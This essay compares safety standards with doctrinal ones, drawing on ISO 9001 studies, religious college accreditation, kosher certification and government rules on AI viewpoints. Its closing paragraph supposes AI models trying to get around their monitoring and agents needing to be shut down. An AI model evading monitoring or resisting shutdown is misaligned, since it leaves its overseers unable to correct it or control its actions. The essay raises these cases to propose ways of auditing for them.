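*Internalization of ISO 9001* (Allur, Heras-Saizarbitoria and Casadesús, 2014) reports a different result from surveys of the same 110 Spanish organisations, all early adopters of the quality standard, in 1999 and 2011. Organisations with internal motives had not used the standard more deeply than the others or benefited more from it. But organisations that did use it more deeply, whatever their motive, gained more in the long run.

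One explanation is that the original motive fades. In 12 years an organisation may change its quality manager several times, and each new manager inherits the system without knowing why it was adopted. Another, from a 2018 study by Cai and Jun that Tarí and colleagues discuss, is that an organisation that already manages quality well may gain little from ISO 9001, even if it adopts the standard for internal reasons, because it has less to improve. That could explain why the committed organisations didn't benefit more, but not why they didn't use the standard more deeply.

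The organisations missing from the second survey may also have affected its results. Organisations that had closed by 2011 could not answer it, and firms that had dropped the standard may be missing too, as in the study of Greek firms. In the invented example below, internal motives do help, but a survey of the remaining firms would barely detect the effect.

| | Firms with internal motives | Firms with external motives |
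|---|---|---|
| Certified at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Benefited from the standard | 60 | 40 |
| Did not benefit and dropped out | 0 | 30 |
| Share of remaining firms that benefited | 60% | 57% |

The real difference in this example is 20 percentage points, but the survey would show three. The Spanish result therefore doesn't prove that motives are irrelevant, though it casts doubt on the idea that good intentions at the start are enough. Like the rest of the research, it links benefits to daily use.

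### Firms that gave up the standard

An average of 60,132 firms a year gave up or lost their ISO 9001 certificates, about 18 per cent of those due to renew, according to figures cited in *A survey on ISO 9001 decertified companies* (Delfino, Peixinho and colleagues, 2023). The data end in 2015.

Delfino and colleagues contacted a random sample of the 237 Portuguese firms that had lost their certificates in 2015. Twenty-seven completed the questionnaire in early 2018. The researchers concluded that these firms had put too much weight on external motives from the start, had never made the standard part of their daily work and had withdrawn when it didn't seem worth the cost.

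The answers don't support the first part of that conclusion very well. Respondents chose from a list of 13 possible motives, of which eight were external, four were internal and one, cutting costs, was both. They picked external motives 48 times and internal ones 26 times, but the list had twice as many external motives. The average external option got six votes and the average internal option six and a half, which is about what random choices would have produced. Improving internal organisation tied for first place with increasing market share and improving the firm's image.

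The study also had no comparison group. Firms that kept their certificates may have had the same mixture of motives, and if so, motives wouldn't explain why these 27 gave theirs up. The respondents were recalling a decision to certify made before 2015, and by then their firms no longer held the certificate. A manager who has given up on a standard may prefer to remember it as something the firm did for its customers.

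In explaining what went wrong, eleven firms said their procedures had fallen behind current best practice, and nine said staff had not followed the procedures as written. Sixteen gave the poor balance of costs and benefits as a reason for leaving, and ten mentioned Portugal's economic crisis. Still, fifteen said the standard had helped them organise their documents, and overall the firms reported internal benefits more often than external ones. More than half said their sales had not fallen after they lost the certificate.

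A better study would ask firms about their motives before certification and follow all of them, including any that drop out. It would measure results using records that managers don't control, such as customer returns or reported pollution. Researchers could still do this for ISO/IEC 42001, because so few companies have adopted it.

### When adoption for show becomes real

Motives can also change after adoption. Tarí and colleagues note that some companies begin with external reasons and later become more interested in internal ones. They suggest that frequent customer audits may encourage this change, because a supplier that has to keep satisfying its customer may become interested in the practices themselves.

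In a 2013 article on corporate social responsibility, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen used the term "aspirational talk" for companies' statements about ideals they don't yet live up to. They argued that such talk, which critics usually call hypocrisy, can help bring about the conduct it describes because employees and outsiders begin to expect it.

A certificate could have this effect through the people a company hires to get it. Suppose a software company certifies its AI management system to satisfy one bank. The manager it appoints to run the system finds that nobody has been recording the model's errors and gets a budget to record them. Engineers start using the records to fix faults. When the bank leaves two years later, the company keeps the records because the engineers would miss them. In a worse case, the certificate satisfies the bank and the journalists who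 had been asking questions, the pressure stops, and the manager spends two weeks a year preparing documents for the auditor.

It can take years to find out which of these has happened. A researcher could compare what a company promised with what it did each year. If the promises were aspirational, the gap should shrink as practice improves. The researcher would have to keep the original promises on file, because a company can also close the gap by quietly promising less.

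Decisions that go against the company's immediate interests would be stronger evidence. If the company postpones a launch because the safety team or the auditor objects, the promise has constrained the company. If the team hasn't changed a decision in several years, either the company was already very careful or the team is there for show. Records of the team's objections would help distinguish these two explanations.

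The White House pledges may provide an early test. Besides hiring an auditor, each of the six companies agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. Some of these companies may be doing this only to please the administration, but the teams and committees could outlast its interest. Researchers could check whether they keep their staff and budgets once that interest ends.

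Anthropic's treatment of its evaluators is another test of the promise it made in September 2026. The company has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review. If it does so, and METR's later reports contain fewer redactions, the promise will have had more effect on the company's conduct over time. The promise will have satisfied critics more than it changed the company if access stays the same while public attention moves elsewhere.

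## How does a safety standard differ from a doctrinal one?

A company can follow most of a safety standard without agreeing with the people who wrote it. That is much harder with a doctrinal standard, which requires an organisation to profess, teach or conform to a body of belief. For example, a machinery standard might require a factory to put a guard over each saw blade, while a Christian accreditor might require a college to publish a statement that God exists in three persons.

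| | Safety standard | Doctrinal standard |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Conduct, such as fitting a guard or testing a model | Assent, such as professing a creed |
| What counts as evidence | Inspections, measurements and records of what people did | Statements, teaching materials and signs of sincerity |
| Who may judge | Anyone with the technical skill | People with standing in the tradition, such as clergy |
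| What justifies a revision | New evidence about harm | A new reading of a sacred text, or a decision by those in authority |
| What is lost if the adopter is insincere | Little, if the practice continues | Most of the purpose |

A safety standard can protect people even if the organisation adopting it doesn't believe in it, but a doctrinal standard depends on sincere belief. If a factory owner thinks blade guards are a waste of money and fits them only to keep a customer, the guards still protect workers' fingers. If a college's board signs a creed it doesn't believe, it misleads the parents who rely on that creed, and the church doesn't get the believing college it wanted.

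This argument works best for equipment. A guard bolted to a saw protects people whatever the owner thinks, but a rule that workers must cut the power before clearing a jam protects them only if they follow it every time. A spending limit written into an AI agent's code is like the guard. A search for dangerous abilities before a model's release is more like the rule, because a bored tester will miss things. The tester must be diligent but doesn't have to share the worries about AI. Someone who finds them silly and still searches hard should find the same faults as an anxious colleague.

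Doctrine can also survive some insincerity, because a lecturer who has lost their faith can still teach a creed accurately, and some students may come to believe it.

### Religious colleges and federal student aid

In American higher education, as with hospitals, accreditation means approval of the institution itself. Colleges seek it voluntarily, but they can take part in federal student aid only if the US Department of Education recognises their accreditor, according to *Department of Education, Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization (AIM)* (2026), a memo from the Washington consultancy Penn Hill Group.

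Many religious colleges depend on federal student aid. In April 2026 the department proposed to withdraw federal loans from programmes whose graduates routinely earn too little. The government estimated that 53 per cent of bachelor's degrees in religion and 89 per cent of master's degrees would fail the test. Philip Dearborn, head of the Association for Biblical Higher Education (ABHE), called the rule an "existential threat", according to Fox News' *Student loan rule would penalize graduates who enter ministry*. A few colleges, such as Grove City College in Pennsylvania, refuse this aid to avoid the rules attached to it.

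ABHE and the Transnational Association of Christian Colleges and Schools (TRACS) are among the accreditors that combine ordinary academic requirements with a statement of faith. The department recognises both. A college must have a faith statement to become an applicant to TRACS. It may write its own, but the statement must be consistent with TRACS's, which affirms a literal Adam and Eve, creation in six literal days, and a Bible free from error in scientific and historical matters.

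TRACS's *Compliance Resource Manual* (2026) lists evidence that a college might submit about its faith statement: the statement's web address, copies of publications that contain it, minutes showing that the board reviewed and approved it, and documents indicating that the board, staff and students have "understood and respected" it. A college could produce all of these even if no one on its board sincerely believed the statement. TRACS's evaluators may learn more by visiting and talking to people, but they can't observe belief directly.

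Most of the other requirements concern conduct. Colleges that use federal aid must keep student loan defaults at an acceptable level, and TRACS expects colleges to publish their graduation rates within one click of the homepage. Someone can check whether a college meets either requirement without sharing its religious beliefs.

ABHE's procedure also mixes the two. According to the *Sample ABHE Accreditation Plan*, a template from a Californian regulator, the Bureau for Private Postsecondary Education, an applicant's chief executive must send a statement that the governing board has affirmed its support for ABHE's Tenets of Faith. The college must also have a board of at least five people, an independent audit every year and at least one class of graduates. Williamson College's *Tenets of Faith* (2006) records that its board approved the Tenets in 2006 and reaffirmed them in 2012. This public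 commitment doesn't show how many board members would have made it if ABHE hadn't asked.

Secular accreditors can find statements of faith troublesome. In November 2021 the Higher Learning Commission put Southwest Baptist University in Missouri on probation. The university's board had adopted narrower statements of faith the year before, including one that called approving of homosexuality sinful. Inside Higher Ed reported that the commission found "significant confusion" about who was bound by these statements, which had eroded academic freedom. One lecturer said that board members had questioned him about homosexuality before he was denied tenure. The commission also objected to an attempt to give the state's Baptist convention more control. It did not object to the university being Baptist, and federal rules would have made such an objection difficult. According to The Christian Post's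 *3 ways the Education Dept. is protecting religious freedom for Christian colleges* (2020), an official assured colleges that accreditors could not count a religious mission against them.

A new federal rule will require college accreditors to make decisions that are neutral about viewpoint and ideology from July 2027. The draft exempted accreditors with a religious mission, and the Education Department made "no substantive changes" to it, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*. Accreditors must also consider how colleges support "intellectual diversity", although the department won't penalise an accreditor solely for lacking a formal policy on it. Critics cited in International Business Times UK's *Trump's 'Secret Weapon' Against Colleges Goes Live in July* (2026) fear that the government will use accreditors to pressure colleges. The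 department replies that the rule gives it no authority to police speech.

The rule also makes it easier for colleges to change accreditors, as Duane Morris' *Competition, Quality And Control* (2026) explains. A college that wants federal aid but dislikes TRACS's creed can therefore leave more easily. Staying with TRACS should then be somewhat better evidence that a college believes in the creed, unless it stays because other accreditors' academic requirements are harder to meet.

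### Did colleges give up their beliefs for recognition and money?

Some historians argue that colleges once did the opposite, loosening their ties to churches to gain status and funds. In *The Dying of the Light* (1998), the Catholic priest James Burtchaell used case studies of colleges from several denominations to argue that they had gradually abandoned any meaningful religious identity. George Marsden's *The Soul of the American University* (1994) described a related change at leading Protestant universities, whose leaders had not intended to make them secular.

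The best evidence that money mattered comes from the Carnegie Foundation, which the industrialist Andrew Carnegie set up in 1905 to pay professors' pensions. It excluded colleges under denominational control, and several changed their charters or cut formal ties with their denominations to qualify. Christianity Today's *Who Paid for Secularization?* (2003) also lists Johns Hopkins, Cornell and Stanford among the research universities that wealthy businessmen created or endowed. Older colleges had to compete with these secular universities for professors and students, so they may have changed even if no donor asked them to.

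Federal student aid can't have started this process, because Congress first tied student benefits to accreditation in 1952, for Korean War veterans, decades after the Carnegie pensions. The process also had other causes. Professors were becoming specialists who cared more about their disciplines than about their colleges' churches, and some colleges wanted to escape interference by clergy. Case studies can't easily separate these causes from money, because they often affected the same colleges at the same time.

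Critics dispute how far the colleges drifted. Samuel Schuman wrote *Seeing the Light* to refute Burtchaell and insisted that "the light still shines brightly", as Commonweal reported. First Things' *The Soul of the American University* describes how state universities supported voluntary religion between the world wars even as compulsory chapel was ending. In the 1920s, for example, the University of Illinois began to let campus ministries teach courses for credit. Marsden's 2021 edition changes his conclusion from a university with "established nonbelief" to a "postsecular" one, according to *New Ground, New Story*.

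Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The Christian Century's *Rest not in peace* notes that Burtchaell judged colleges by their Christian distinctiveness. By that measure, a college that replaced compulsory chapel with popular courses on world religions had declined, but someone who cared about students' interest in religion might say it had improved. Safety researchers also argue about measures, but they can usually agree that certain outcomes, such as an amputated finger, count as injuries.

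### Kosher food

Kosher certification has religious rules, but manufacturers don't have to believe in them. Jewish dietary law forbids, among other things, pork, shellfish and mixing meat with milk. A biscuit maker that wants a kosher mark sends a certifying agency a list of its ingredients and suppliers. An inspector then visits the factory to check, for instance, whether an emulsifier comes from animal fat and whether the factory uses the same ovens for meat pies. The company pays a fee and accepts further visits, some unannounced.

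In *Kosher* (2013), the law professor Timothy Lytton estimates that more than 12 million Americans buy food because it is kosher, and that only 8 per cent of them are religious Jews. The rest include Muslims, vegetarians, people with allergies and people who think kosher food is cleaner. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to get certified, and their food is equally kosher whether or not the owner believes in the rules.

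By the table's criteria, kosher certification resembles a safety standard in what it requires of manufacturers and what counts as evidence, but a doctrinal standard in who may judge and how the rules change. Chemists can tell a rabbi that an additive contains animal fat, but the rabbi decides whether it makes the food forbidden. In 1935 Rabbi Tobias Geffen of Atlanta learned that Coca-Cola contained a little glycerine from animal fat. The company switched to a vegetable source, and Geffen approved the drink without any change to Jewish dietary law.

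The inspectors' beliefs matter more than the manufacturer's. Agencies generally rely on observant Jews, whose word carries weight in religious law. Lytton thinks that their sense of mission helps keep the system reliable, but he doesn't attribute its success to piety alone. Fraud was common in the American kosher meat trade in the early twentieth century, when businesses often paid their inspectors directly. Modern agencies collect the fees from businesses and pay the inspectors. They also rely on their competitors' certification of ingredients, so they have reason to watch one another, and a core of vigilant customers reports mistakes.

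A few kosher rules do depend on a person's intention. The unleavened bread that Jews eat to fulfil the commandment at Passover must be made for that purpose, and bakers often say so aloud as they work. A supervisor can hear the words but can't check whether the baker means them. TRACS has the same difficulty with a college's creed.

### Making insincerity expensive

Religious groups can discourage insincere members by demanding sacrifices from everyone who joins. In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone asked why some groups demand things that seem to benefit nobody, such as odd clothes or a restricted diet. He argued that members of a congregation benefit from one another's enthusiasm, so people who turn up occasionally and contribute little make the congregation worse for everyone else.

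Suppose a group has ten committed members who each give it eight hours a week and ten half-hearted members who each give it two, so the average across the group is five hours. For every hour in that average, a committed member gets one point of benefit and a half-hearted member gets 0.3. The group then introduces a dress code that takes 2.5 points from every member through embarrassment and lost friendships.

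| | Committed member | Half-hearted member |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit before the dress code, at an average of 5 hours | 5 | 1.5 |
| Benefit after it, if only committed members stay (8 hours) | 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 | 2.4 − 2.5 = −0.1 |

The half-hearted members leave, and the committed ones are better off despite the dress code. Iannaccone also pointed out that strange clothes make life outside the group less pleasant, so members who stay spend more time inside it.

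As in Spence's model, a burdensome demand screens people because only some of them find it worth meeting. TRACS's creed may work this way, since a college that professes a six-day creation is likely to put off some applicants and scientists. But a demand screens out the insincere only if the burden outweighs what they would gain by pretending. A college in danger of losing its federal aid might accept a great deal of embarrassment to keep it.

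A 2003 article by Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler on 83 nineteenth-century American communes gives the theory some support. Religious communes that demanded more of their members tended to last longer, but the study found no such relationship among secular ones. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the theory to AI companies. A safety standard full of pointless paperwork might drive away half-hearted companies, but it would also take time from testing, and those companies would go on selling AI. It makes more sense to impose demands that also reduce harm.

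### Rules about the views AI systems express

Some AI rules concern political viewpoints. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts, which includes acknowledging uncertainty. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

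A company can avoid the order by not selling to the government. One that does sell must accept the principles in its contract, and may have to pay to remove its model if the agency cancels for non-compliance. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025, giving agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The guidance relies heavily on documents. Agencies ask vendors for their usage policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report biased answers. They can also ask for more, such as bias test results or the developer's standing instructions to the model.

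The case for the order is that a government serving people of every political view shouldn't buy a tool that quietly takes sides. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders. Opponents object that the order names one side's ideas as dogma and doesn't say how to recognise neutrality. An answer about affirmative action that one administration considers balanced might strike the next as partisan. Vendors might also change the model they sell to everyone, to avoid maintaining a separate one for the government. Vendors can disclose a judgement instead of removing it, which answers part of this objection.

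Developers can test for some kinds of bias. In November 2025 Anthropic published a method that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, in which the two prompts in each pair ask for help from opposing political positions. A model fails a pair if it writes a persuasive essay for one side and three reluctant sentences for the other. The test measures the model's conduct, so a vendor with any political opinions could pass. But somebody still has to decide which questions deserve equal treatment, because a model should not argue with equal confidence that vaccines do and do not cause autism.

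China's rules for generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China are mandatory. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, require these services to uphold "core socialist values", a Communist Party list that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The content they forbid includes material that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or promotes terrorism. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities.

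A technical document from 2024 set numerical thresholds for these values. A company had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it was supposed to refuse. It could refuse no more than 5 per cent of a separate set on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a developer couldn't pass by making the model refuse every sensitive question. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

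The Chinese government says the rules protect national security and the public interest while the industry develops. The rules also give companies a clearer target than the American order does. Critics call the political parts censorship, and there is evidence that models trained under these rules can mislead users. In September 2025 a US government testing centre reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated inaccurate or misleading party narratives four times as often as American models. The centre belongs to a rival government and chose the narratives, but its finding is consistent with what the rules require.

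Neither government asks developers to believe anything. A Chinese engineer who despises the party can build a model that passes the tests, and its users will read what the party wants them to read. The rules resemble kosher certification in that an authority decides what is acceptable and inspectors check the product. They are closest to doctrine in how they change. A party decision would justify a new definition of core socialist values, but a fall in the number of people harmed wouldn't. The American order is mixed, since evidence can settle whether an answer is truthful but often not whether it is neutral.

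### Value judgements in safety standards

Safety standards also contain value judgements, for example about fairness. Suppose a bank uses AI to predict which borrowers will default. Half of group A and a fifth of group B will default. The software catches 80 per cent of future defaulters in both groups, and 80 per cent of the people it flags in each group do default. It seems to treat the groups equally.

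| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will default | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| Share of reliable borrowers flagged wrongly | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be turned down by mistake. Better engineering can shrink this gap, but can't close it completely while the software makes mistakes and the other two rates stay equal. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved this in a 2017 paper, using the relationship

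wrongly flagged share = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

where p is the share of the group that will default, v is the share of flagged people who really do, and c is the share of defaulters the software catches. If v and c are the same for both groups but p is different, the wrongly flagged shares must differ as well. A standard that requires equal treatment has to specify which of these rates should be equal, or leave the company to decide. Statistics can show what each choice costs, but not which group of people ought to bear the cost.

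Deciding how much risk is acceptable involves a similar choice. Engineers may be able to estimate how often a self-driving car will kill someone, but they have no special authority on how many deaths its benefits justify.

These judgements alone don't make a standard doctrinal. A bank can equalise the error rates its regulator chose while thinking others mattered more, and its borrowers get the same protection as if it agreed. But the judgements do weaken the argument that anyone with technical skill may judge, because the people affected have as good a claim as the engineers to help choose the measure.

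### When harm is too rare to measure

Safety standards are harder to distinguish from doctrinal ones when nobody can tell whether a practice works. If a system completes n independent runs without a particular failure, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that an AI agent causes a disaster less than once in a million tasks would therefore take about three million tasks without one. The tests would also have to resemble real use, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A catastrophe that has never happened, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, has no accident record to check the tests against.

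Auditors then have to rely more on what companies write and declare. ISO/IEC 42001 requires top managers to demonstrate commitment, approve an AI policy and make sure staff know about it. An auditor might look at minutes showing the policy's approval, the page where the company published it and records of staff training. TRACS accepts very similar evidence for a statement of faith.

However, TRACS wants the faith statement for its own sake, while an auditor wants the AI policy because it should lead to safer conduct. If researchers found that companies with such policies caused just as much harm as those without them, the standards body would have a good reason to drop the requirement. TRACS would have no reason to remove the Trinity from its required beliefs because of a study of graduates' earnings or exam results.

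This difference is smaller in practice if no such study is possible. The committee that revises the standard must then rely on experts' opinions, and companies may keep a useless requirement for years because dropping it would look irresponsible. AI safety standards have therefore moved some way towards doctrine in the evidence they accept and, for the rarest harms, in how committees revise them, but very little in what they require. A requirement to test for dangerous abilities is not doctrinal, because a sceptic can run the tests, whereas a requirement that employees declare that AI could wipe out humanity would be.

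Auditors can limit the drift by measuring more common events that might precede a disaster, as aviation authorities do with near misses. They could count how often a model tries to get around its monitoring, or hold unannounced drills to time how long staff take to shut down a misbehaving agent. These measures would still leave uncertainty about the worst outcomes, but a company could fail them even with a well-written policy.
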